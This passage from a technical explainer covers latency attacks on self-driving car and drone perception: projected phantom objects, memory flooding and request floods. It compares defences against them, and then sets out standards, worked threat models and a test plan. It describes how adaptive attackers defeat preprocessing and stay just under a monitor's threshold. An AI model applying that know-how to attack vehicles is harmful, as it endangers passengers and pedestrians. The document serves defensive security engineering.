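With RT-DETR, the strictest whole-frame cap lets through only 42% of the detections in ordinary images. It removes an 8% slowdown that caused no missed deadlines with this tracker, so at this attack strength the defence does more damage than the attack. The argument for using the cap depends on stronger attacks, such as the 32-level patterns that made some trackers miss every deadline, but the cap's published results cover only 8-level attacks.

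The grid cap is meant to stop an attacker from scattering phantoms across the image. With RT-DETR, it kept fewer real detections than the cap of 10 and allowed a larger slowdown. This is probably because real road users cluster in a few cells, for example at a crossing, while phantoms can fill cells that would otherwise be empty.

A vehicle could also discard irrelevant kinds of object before tracking. Many TrackFlood phantoms were chairs, umbrellas and dining tables, so this filter would remove part of the flood with almost no downside. An attacker could respond by producing only phantom cars and pedestrians, though nobody has tested this for TrackFlood. Exempting pedestrians from a cap has a similar problem, because an attacker could evade the cap by creating phantom pedestrians.

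### Limiting what the tracker keeps

A cap on detections doesn't stop phantom tracks from accumulating over many frames. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, describe a defence that works inside the tracker, where SlowTrack's phantoms build up. It has three parts:

1. Caps limit how many tracks and detections enter each round of matching. These are always on.
2. A limit on new tracks applies as soon as the tracker's workload looks unusual. In the tests, the limit was 15 per frame.
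3. If at least three of the last five frames look unusual, the software deletes tracks that meet two of three conditions: they are very new, have few matches or have low confidence.

The software detects unusual behaviour from counts, such as the number of tracks and the share that are matched. Gu and colleagues did not use processing time because a hot or busy computer would set off the alarm.

Each matching cap was set to cover 99% of normal frames. ByteTrack matches in three rounds, and for the main test video the caps were 24 tracks by 20 detections, 4 by 19, and 2 by 4. The tracker therefore never compared more than 480 + 76 + 8 = 564 pairs per frame.

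The next table shows how each part affected a SlowTrack attack on a Jetson AGX Orin. Without an attack or defence, tracking took 3.27 ms and no frame exceeded the 50 ms deadline.

| Defence | Average tracking time under attack | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Limiting new tracks and deleting suspicious ones | 44.18 ms | 100% |
| Matching caps only | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
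| All three | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

The caps alone were not enough because tracks left out of the matching stayed in memory and the tracker still had to update them. In the software used for the tests, many of these tracks never expired.

On ordinary video, TrackShield adds about 1 ms per frame and lowers the standard tracking score from 57.57 to 56.51. It harms accuracy much more during an attack. In the attack test, it removed nearly all the false objects, but also most of the real ones the tracker would still have found. The defended tracker missed 12,047 of the 12,075 labelled objects, while the undefended one missed 8,263 and reported 189,508 false ones.

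Gu and colleagues say that TrackShield is meant to keep the tracker responsive, and that a prompt but poor result gives the vehicle's fallback a chance to act. This works only if the vehicle treats TrackShield's alarm as a loss of perception. If the planner instead treats the tracker's nearly empty list as an empty road, the defence causes it to miss hazards that it would otherwise have been warned about late.

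TrackShield can also do harm when the attack fails. On one crowded video, SlowTrack raised the average number of tracks only from 41.5 to 50.2 and slowed the pipeline by 6%. TrackShield still cut the number of tracks to 4, about a tenth of normal. An attacker might therefore make the defence remove most tracks with a pattern too weak to slow the pipeline much.

A poorly chosen setting can make TrackShield harm tracking even without an attack. With a more sensitive alarm, it intervened on almost every ordinary frame and the tracking score fell to 17.43. Gu and colleagues also set the caps using clean frames from the same videos they tested, but a car that drives from a quiet street to a busy junction would need caps that suit both.

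The tested attack could change the image without limit, which may exaggerate the loss of accuracy. But the attacker didn't adapt to the defence, which may make the defence look stronger than it is. An adaptive attacker could target computation that the caps don't limit. With the version of BoT-SORT that runs an appearance network, TrackShield cut tracking time only from 26.65 s to 10.94 s, because that network runs before the caps apply. A tracker like this also needs a cap before the appearance network.

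### Training the detector to ignore phantoms

Underload, the defence in *Can't Slow me Down*, retrains the detector on attacked images. It alters each image to make the detector more confident that the background contains objects, then trains the detector to reject these phantoms. It focuses on the background because an attacker can create a phantom there with smaller changes than on a real object.

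The training also adjusts the strength of the protection to suit the vehicle's hardware, so that attacked images produce about as many candidates as the computer can process in time. A faster computer can process more candidates, so its detector needs less protection and can keep more of its normal accuracy.

On a Jetson Orin NX, Underload raised the output under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second. It lowered YOLOv5s's normal accuracy score from 73.3 to 68.9 on VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, but from 50.7 to 34.6 on driving images, a loss of about a third. YOLOv8s's score on the same driving images fell by about a quarter, from 53.4 to 39.3.

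A vehicle would have that drawback on every journey, whether or not anyone attacked it. With Underload, YOLOv5s scored 26.5 instead of 4.7 on driving images under the Overload attack, so Underload preserves much more accuracy during an attack than TrackShield does. But Underload limits the average number of candidates, so a single image could still exceed the limit, which an admission cap would prevent.

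### Cleaning the image

Compression and blurring can remove the small pixel changes that many attacks rely on. Purification uses a generative model to redraw the image without the suspected attack, but this can itself take too long for a system with only a few milliseconds to spare. Random resizing takes much less computation. According to Gu and colleagues, *Beyond PhantomSponges* found that randomly changing the image's height cut NMS time by up to 90% on an attacked YOLOv5 model.

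These results may not hold against an attacker who knows about the defence. If the software resizes images at random, the attacker can compute a pattern that works on average across many sizes. Compression is harder to attack directly because it rounds values, so the attacker can't calculate how a tiny pixel change affects the result. Attackers usually get around this by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation while computing the pattern.

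In the GateDrain study, Gu and colleagues used both techniques against 12 preprocessing methods and report that adaptive attacks defeated them. They tested an image classifier, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a driving detector, but it is still a good reason not to rely on preprocessing alone. Mild compression may also fail to remove a pattern that works through a projector and a real lens, because such a pattern has already survived some blurring.

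### Limiting time and hardware

A time limit on NMS or tracking prevents long delays but discards late results, so it works better if the software can pass on partial ones. Simple NMS starts with the most confident boxes, so stopping it early could still leave the clearest objects. Software that calculates every overlap before choosing any boxes would have nothing to pass on if stopped during that step.

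The limit must also suit ordinary driving. With a slow combination such as RT-DETR and BoT-SORT, a 33 ms limit would probably discard most results even without an attack. The planner should also check when the camera captured each frame, because a result can meet every stage's limit and still be too old after waiting in a queue.

Time limits don't stop another program from taking the hardware that perception needs. Reserving processor cores and cache helps, but programs can still block each other's access to shared memory. A bandwidth regulator caps each program's memory traffic over a short period and pauses any program that reaches its cap. This kind of cap saved the ContainerDrone quadcopter in the test described earlier.

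A limit on a program's memory traffic that is low enough to be safe may be too low to be useful, because a program can overload one memory bank with a tiny share of the chip's peak traffic. Setting a separate limit for each bank lets the program use more memory bandwidth overall without overloading any of them. Running third-party apps on a separate computer is a stronger defence, but it is easier in a car than on a small drone.

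### Checking messages, files and sensors

Authentication doesn't limit how much a trusted program or vehicle sends, so the receiver also needs to limit how many messages it processes from each sender. Before it checks any credentials, it should apply another limit that takes less computation. For cooperative perception, where one message can cause a long delay, the car also needs an admission cap and should run its own detector separately.

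A vehicle can detect an altered model by comparing the model file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, with a trusted value. Tsai and colleagues tested this on their QCar research vehicle. In one run, the software detected a malicious change within 0.030 s and restored the original file in another 0.002 s. In a separate driving test at about 0.33 m/s, the car switched to a backup perception module after the change and still stopped correctly at a stop sign 10 seconds later.

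The check ran only every 1 to 5 seconds in the tests, so a change made just after one check could go unnoticed until the next. It also can't detect a model that was already poisoned when the manufacturer recorded the trusted hash. To help against image attacks, the backup needs to be a different kind of module, since a second copy of the same detector would slow down on the same pattern.

Using different types of sensors helps for a similar reason. Tsai and colleagues note that adding more sensors does little against an attacker who targets a sensor they already understand. A light that blinds one camera can also blind an identical camera beside it, but it won't jam a radar. A system that combines different types can still fail if someone attacks several at once.

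A vehicle also has to detect that a sensor has been blinded before it can switch to another. Tsai and colleagues' best blinding detector identified 89% of attack samples, but its published scores imply false alarms on about 22% of normal samples. A separate analysis of part of the data gives 3.98% false alarms and no missed attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. Even at 3.98%, a monitor that made 10 independent checks a second would raise a false alarm about every 2.5 seconds. To avoid reacting to false alarms, it would need several alarms in a row before acting, which would delay the response to a real attack.

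### A separate channel for braking or flight

A simple safety channel can protect the vehicle even when its main perception is badly delayed. In a car, it could check each lidar scan for anything solid in the car's path within stopping distance. It would not need object classes, NMS or a tracker, so phantom objects in the camera image would not slow it down. With a response time of 0.2 s, it would need a range of only about 17 m to stop the car from 50 km/h on a dry road.

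A channel this simple can't recognise a red light, and it may brake for steam or a drifting plastic bag. Raising its threshold would reduce false stops but make it more likely to miss a real obstacle. An attacker who can remove points from the lidar data could also defeat it, so it protects better against an overloaded camera system than against an attack on the lidar.

The channel must also have its own processor, memory and connection to the brakes. ContainerDrone had a simple safety controller outside the container, but the drone still crashed when a program inside the container flooded the memory it shared with the controller. On a drone, the separate channel can be the flight controller's own chip with a small distance sensor. This can stop the drone before it hits a wall, though the extra weight lowers its safe speed.

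### Sharing a remote server

Drones and delivery robots that send difficult images to a server need protection from other users' requests. Gu and colleagues propose Bounded Escalation, which limits how much work the server accepts without trying to identify attacks:

- Each user can send a burst of up to 5 images, and then 0.69 images a second on average.
- The server has room for 64 requests, and unauthenticated users can't take the last 32 places.
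- Authenticated users' requests go first.
- If the server rejects an image, the device uses its own answer.

The limit on each user fails if an attacker creates many identities. In one minute, a single identity can send at most 5 + 0.69 × 60 = 46 images, so 250 identities can send about 11,600, while the server can process only about 2,190. Gu and colleagues therefore add an optional limit on all unauthenticated users together, which allows at most 20 + 14.95 × 60 = 917 images in the same minute.

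In a simulated attack, 25 attackers used 250 identities. Without the overall limit, 0.1% of the server requests accepted from authenticated users took more than 100 ms, compared with 90.5% of those from honest users who hadn't authenticated. With the limit, almost no user waited that long, but estimated accuracy for all honest users fell from 89.7% to 85.5% because more devices relied on their own answers.

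A company that runs all the robots on its server can avoid most of this overhead by authenticating each robot. But the defence works only if attackers don't have valid credentials. The simulation left out network delays, so a real robot would wait longer.

### When the fallback becomes the target

Any automatic response gives an attacker something to trigger. If a car stops whenever perception is late, an attacker can strand it by briefly delaying perception. Protesters have stranded cars using traffic cones, without delaying perception. A more sensitive alarm for late perception better protects passengers from late braking, but it also makes the car easier to strand.

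The vehicle can reduce this risk by slowing down first and stopping only if the problem continues. It also needs a rule for returning to normal speed. If it waits for 10 seconds of good results, an attacker who causes one short fault every 9 seconds can keep it slow indefinitely. A shorter wait lets it recover sooner, but it may then be speeding up when the next fault occurs.

Rate limits on braking are dangerous because the third obstacle in a minute may be a real person. They make more sense after the car has stopped. For example, a car could try a limited number of times to continue at walking pace before it asks for help, provided an independent sensor shows the path is clear. An operator could also limit how many cars may enter a junction where several have recently stopped, so that one false obstacle doesn't trap a queue of them.

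Human confirmation is too slow for braking. A car at 50 km/h covers 139 m in the 10 seconds a remote worker might need to look at the scene. Human confirmation is better suited to decisions that can wait and where a mistake would be serious, such as grounding a whole fleet or leaving a stopped car where it is.

An attacker can also overload the workers who handle confirmations. If each confirmation takes 30 seconds, 10 workers can handle 20 a minute, and the last of 100 cars that stop together waits 5 minutes. The operator could reserve some workers for urgent cases, much as Bounded Escalation reserves places on a server, so that a car blocking an ambulance doesn't have to wait behind dozens that are safely parked. A drone hovering on a low battery may not have 5 minutes, so it needs to be able to land without waiting for an answer.

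## How is a threat model for such a system written and tested?

Developers can use a threat model only if they can turn each entry into a requirement and a test. They can't test "perception may run late" until they give it a limit, such as "while the car is moving, its newest camera result must never be more than 0.5 s old".

Published lists of threats offer little help with timing, so a developer who starts from one has to add it separately. The threat table by Tsai and colleagues gives an attack surface, an impact and a mitigation for each layer of the vehicle, but has no column for a deadline or a fallback. Khan and colleagues sort 48 studies of attacks on perception by goal, and the goals in their table are misclassified objects, missed or mistracked objects, and misdetected lanes.

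### Standards for road vehicles

None of the main standards limits how much an image may slow perception. The last column of the table shows how close each one comes to setting such a limit.

| Document | Edition or status | What it requires | Computing time that depends on the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/SAE 21434, cybersecurity engineering | 2021 | A threat analysis and risk assessment | Left to the developer |
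| UN Regulation 155, vehicle cybersecurity | In force since 2021, and for all new cars in the EU since July 2024 | An approved security management system and a risk assessment for each vehicle type | Missing from its list of threats, but manufacturers must consider other relevant risks |
| ISO 26262, functional safety | 2018, with work on a third edition under way | Handling of faults before they cause harm | Requires an estimate of execution time, but doesn't cover attacks |
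| ISO 21448, safety of the intended functionality | 2022 | A search for ordinary conditions in which a fault-free system is dangerous | Covers naturally crowded scenes and excludes attacks |
| ISO/PAS 8800, safety and artificial intelligence | 2024, a specification with less standing than a full standard | Safety requirements, data and testing for AI components | Left to the developer |

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the developer lists what needs protecting, such as the tracker's output, and the harm that would follow if it lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. The developer then describes how an attacker could cause that harm, rates the attack's feasibility and impact, and combines the ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. A late result counts as a loss of availability. But the standard gives no method for finding the scenes that slow a tracker, so a team unaware of latency attacks could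 follow every step and still miss them.

Regulation 155 requires a similar assessment before a car can be sold in the countries that apply it. Its list of threats includes flooding a vehicle system with junk data, but not an ordinary-sized image that takes extra computation to process. The US does not use this approval system, so a robotaxi built and operated only there does not have to comply.

ISO 26262 deals with timing most directly, through its fault-tolerant time interval, the time between a fault and the harm it could cause if no safety mechanism responds. Detecting the fault and reaching a safe state must take less time than that. If a fault could cause a collision after 1 s and stopping the car takes 0.6 s, the car has less than 0.4 s to detect the fault. A monitor that waits for the tracker to finish before checking how long it took would detect a 2.5 s delay too late. The monitor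 needs a timer that can expire while the tracker is still running.

The standard also requires developers to show that less critical software can't interfere with critical software, for example by blocking its execution. Meeting this requirement prevents much of the harm from a program that deliberately floods memory, even if the developer was only considering faulty programs.

The required execution-time estimate is harder to get right. Gu and colleagues warn that a worst-case time derived from ordinary inputs is unsafe once an attacker can influence the workload. The longest time measured during an attack isn't a proven maximum either, since a better attack might produce a longer one.

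ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 cover different causes of the same technical problem. The safety team is responsible under ISO 21448 if a festival crowd overloads the tracker, but the security team is responsible under ISO/SAE 21434 if a projector does so by creating the same number of phantom people. The safety team should therefore report every scene that slows perception to the security team, because an attacker may be able to imitate it.

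### Rules for drones flown beyond sight

In the US, operators normally have to keep commercial drones in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes an exception. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, that would allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on 3 December that the final version was still under federal review.

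Until the rule takes effect, operators need individual approvals. According to dpa-AFX's *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026), the FAA gave the company Skyways a waiver to fly a drone from Louisiana to an offshore Shell platform.

The U.S. Department of Transportation describes the proposal as performance-based, meaning it sets the required result and leaves the method largely to industry. According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, manufacturers would test their drones against industry consensus standards instead of obtaining traditional airworthiness certificates. Any specific limit on computing time would therefore probably come from those standards.

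Drones would also need to detect and avoid other aircraft, according to *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) by the US law firm Crowell & Moring. The FAA reopened public comment on that requirement for two weeks in early 2026. The firm's *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025) describes new security duties for the drone industry, including protecting a drone's equipment, systems and networks. MeriTalk's *FAA Proposes Tougher Cyber Rules for Drones in New Flight Plan* adds that all non-recreational operators would need cybersecurity policies. A general duty to protect a drone's systems covers a program that floods memory, but it doesn't specify how late an obstacle detection may be.

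In the EU, operators of higher-risk drone flights must assess the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, usually with a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) adopted SORA version 2.5 in September 2025 but left version 2.0 in force. EASA's list of *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM)* includes another update covering SORA 2.5, dated 20 November 2026.

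Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025) gave operators until 31 March 2026 to submit new applications under SORA 2.0. Norwegian permits last two years, so some drones may fly under SORA 2.0 until 2028.

Version 2.0 does contain time limits for avoiding other aircraft. A drone must respond to its remote pilot's command within 3 or 5 seconds, depending on the airspace. This limits the delay between the pilot's command and the drone's response, but not the time the drone's own computer takes to detect an obstacle.

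### A robotaxi facing projected phantom objects

Suppose a robotaxi drives through an underground car park at 10 km/h to pick up passengers, and must be able to stop for a pedestrian who steps out 3 m ahead. The car, its settings and all the numbers marked "assumed" are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the car react too late to a pedestrian |
| Channel | Light projected onto a wall |
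| Knowledge | The detector's published weights (assumed) |
| Stage | The tracker, which normally takes 10 ms of the pipeline's 60 ms (assumed) |
| Ceiling | 9,000 tracks, from 300 boxes a frame kept for 30 frames (assumed) |
| Deadline | 0.29 s to process a frame (calculated) |
| Fallback | Brake when the newest result comes from an image more than 0.5 s old (assumed) |
| Consequence | A blocked car park, or a collision if the fallback fails |
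| Strength of evidence | Good for the delay, weak for a collision |

The distance determines the deadline. Assuming the car brakes at 7 m/s², it needs 0.55 m to stop and covers the other 2.45 m in 0.88 s. Assuming planning takes 0.1 s and the brakes take 0.2 s to respond, perception has 0.58 s left. In the worst case, the software has to process two frames in that time, so each may take at most 0.29 s. The tracker can therefore take up to 230 ms longer than normal, which makes it 24 times slower.

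The ceiling shows whether any attack could slow the tracker that much. The developer fills the tracker with 9,000 artificial tracks and times it on the car's computer. If the tracker takes 150 ms, the pipeline still meets the deadline, and no projected pattern can make the pipeline miss it by slowing the tracker alone. If the tracker takes 1.2 s, the attack is possible in principle.

SlowPerception reports average times with the OC-SORT tracker that would miss this deadline. DetStorm reports an average time on two newer graphics cards that would meet it, although its longest times would not.

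Suppose the tracker takes 1.2 s. Without a fallback, the car might respond to the pedestrian only after 2.5 s or more, and would hit them at its full 10 km/h. With the fallback, it starts braking within 0.7 s, including the brakes' delay, and stops about half a metre short of them.

The fallback prevents the collision but lets an attacker block the car park by making the car stop on the exit ramp. This attack needs its own entry in the threat model, with a different goal and an easier target, since 0.25 s per frame is enough to trigger the stop. The entry should mention that a traffic cone might have the same effect.

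The evidence that these attacks could cause a collision is weak because nobody has used a projector to delay perception in a real car while it was driving itself. The published tests also don't show which tracker a commercial robotaxi uses or how it responds to old results.

### A delivery drone facing a program that floods memory

This hypothetical drone flies between buildings at 8 m/s. It can detect obstacles 10 m ahead and brake at 5 m/s² (all assumed). Its main computer runs obstacle detection, visual localisation and a customer's mapping program. The flight controller has its own chip and memory.

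| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Crash a drone, or make the operator ground the fleet |
| Channel | An update to the mapping program |
| Knowledge | The type of computer, but nothing about the detector |
| Stage | Everything on the main computer that uses shared memory |
| Ceiling | Unknown until the developer limits and tests the program's memory traffic |
| Deadline | 0.175 s to process a frame, normally 40 ms (assumed) |
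| Fallback | Brake when the newest result comes from an image more than 0.3 s old, then hover by satellite navigation and land (assumed) |
| Consequence | A lost delivery, or a collision if the fallback fails |
| Strength of evidence | Strong for the slowdown, limited for a crash |

The drone needs 6.4 m to brake, which leaves 3.6 m, or 0.45 s of flight. Tilting takes an assumed 0.1 s, so perception has 0.35 s, or 0.175 s for each of two frames. The attack therefore has to make perception about 4.4 times slower. In the contention tests described earlier, vision benchmarks on small computers ran 32 and 81 times slower, so the threat is credible unless the drone's computer is much better protected than those were.

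The software's limit on boxes and tracks also limits the number of phantom objects. Memory requests have no such limit unless the developer sets one by restricting the mapping program's traffic to each memory bank. The developer then runs perception alongside a test program that uses all of the permitted traffic in the most harmful way the developer can find.

The fallback can stop the drone about 0.4 m before the obstacle because the flight controller doesn't share the memory under attack. If the flight controller ran on the same chip as the perception software, the check and the braking command could be late too, and the drone might lose its balance, as the ContainerDrone quadcopter did.

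In Bechtel and Yun's localisation test, memory contention caused position errors that a check on the age of results might miss. The flight controller should therefore also compare the visual position with readings from its other sensors. Being able to hover by satellite navigation matters for the same reason.

Evidence that this attack can cause a crash is limited because nobody has published a flight test of it on a drone that relies on its own vision.

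### Combining feasibility and severity

The security team rates how feasible an attack is, and the safety team rates how severe the resulting harm could be. ISO/SAE 21434 connects the two ratings by taking its safety impact ratings from the severity classes in ISO 26262.

The standard also includes an example points scale for feasibility, on which a higher total means a harder attack. Totals up to 13 mean high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The next table applies this scale and the standard's example risk matrix to both cases. All the ratings in the table are assumed. The standard covers only road vehicles.

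| | Robotaxi, published detector | Robotaxi, private detector | Drone, outside intruder | Drone, program's own supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 4 | 4 | 17 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunity | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total and feasibility | 14, medium | 21, low | 30, very low | 8, high |
| Safety impact | Major | Major | Severe | Severe |
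| Risk, from 1 to 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The drone's risk ranges from 2 to 5 depending only on who the attacker is. An outsider has to break into the supplier's update system first, while the supplier can already send updates. A single entry for "memory flooding" would hide this difference.

The scores are judgements, and a small change in one can alter the risk rating. If the first robotaxi attack scored one point lower, its feasibility would rise to high and its risk to 4. A private detector lowers the risk only while its weights stay secret. The fallback reduces the severity even if the weights leak, so it is probably the better investment.

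ISO 26262 combines severity with ratings for exposure and controllability, and both need care here. Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. A random fault will rarely coincide with a rare situation, but an attacker can wait for one. Controllability is how well the driver or other people could prevent the harm. A robotaxi has no driver, so only the pedestrian could prevent the harm, and a developer should normally assume the worst controllability rating.

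The two teams have to exchange results more than once. The safety team supplies the deadline, the security team works out whether an attacker could make the system miss it, and the safety team designs a fallback. The security team then assesses whether an attacker could trigger that fallback.

### The test plan

Developers should time the system on the vehicle's own computer after it has warmed up, in its normal power mode and with every other program running. They should measure from when the camera captures an image to when the vehicle receives a command. An average slowdown measured on a desktop computer can't show whether the vehicle has any slack left. Developers should ideally test each stage's ceiling with artificial loads first, because the results don't depend on how good the available attacks are.

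The baseline should be the worst normal scenes, such as a busy crossing in the rain, and the developers should choose them before they see any attack results. An attack that makes an easy 5 ms frame 10 times slower raises its processing time to 50 ms, which still meets a 100 ms deadline. An attack that makes a difficult 80 ms frame only twice as slow raises its time to 160 ms, so the frame misses the deadline.

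Gu and colleagues also warn against counting repeated timings of one input as separate attacks. Replaying one attacked image 1,000 times shows how much the computer's timing varies but tests only one attack.

The test plan should record how many deadlines the system misses in a row, because two tests with the same average slowdown can leave the vehicle without timely results for different lengths of time. Suppose 30 of 300 frames are late in each of two tests, at 30 frames a second. The vehicle gets nine timely results between late ones if the late frames are evenly spaced, but none for a full second if they are consecutive.

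A count of missed deadlines also does not distinguish a result that is 1 ms late from one that is 1 s late, so the plan should include the tardiness of each result, max(0, f − d), where f is the completion time and d is the deadline.

Recovery time should be measured from the end of the attack until the queue, the number of tracks and the age of results return to normal. Suppose the robotaxi's tracker has reached its 9,000-track ceiling when the pattern goes out of view. The false tracks expire after 30 processed frames, but the overloaded tracker processes those frames slowly. If it speeds up steadily as the tracks expire, recovery takes roughly 20 s. An average taken only while the pattern is in view would omit this delay.

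The plan also needs an attacker who knows the defence and its settings. Suppose the drone's monitor measured the time between results instead of the age of the images, with a limit of 0.25 s. An attacker who held processing at 0.24 s per frame would never trigger it, but the drone could respond to an obstacle 0.48 s late and hit it at about 3 m/s. A test with a full-strength attack would trigger the monitor immediately and make the defence look sound.

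Limits on individual stages can fail in a similar way. If three stages may each take up to 30 ms and the whole pipeline must finish within 80 ms, an attacker can make the pipeline miss its deadline by pushing all three stages close to their limits without exceeding any of them.

Few defences have been tested against an adaptive attacker. Gu and colleagues conclude that none in their survey had been tested against an adaptive latency attack, but the survey also lists the preprocessing methods that failed against adaptive attacks in the GateDrain study.

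Finally, the developers should state the fallback and test the vehicle with it switched on and off. An average slowdown doesn't show whether the vehicle crashes, stops in a live lane or parks safely. The tests should also include long periods of normal driving, to count how often the fallback stops the vehicle for no reason.

A few successful runs are weak evidence that crashes are rare. Ten runs without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Sixty runs without a crash lower that limit to about 5%. These limits apply only to the conditions tested. A new detector, tracker, image size or third-party program can change the timing, so developers should repeat the affected tests after each update of this kind.
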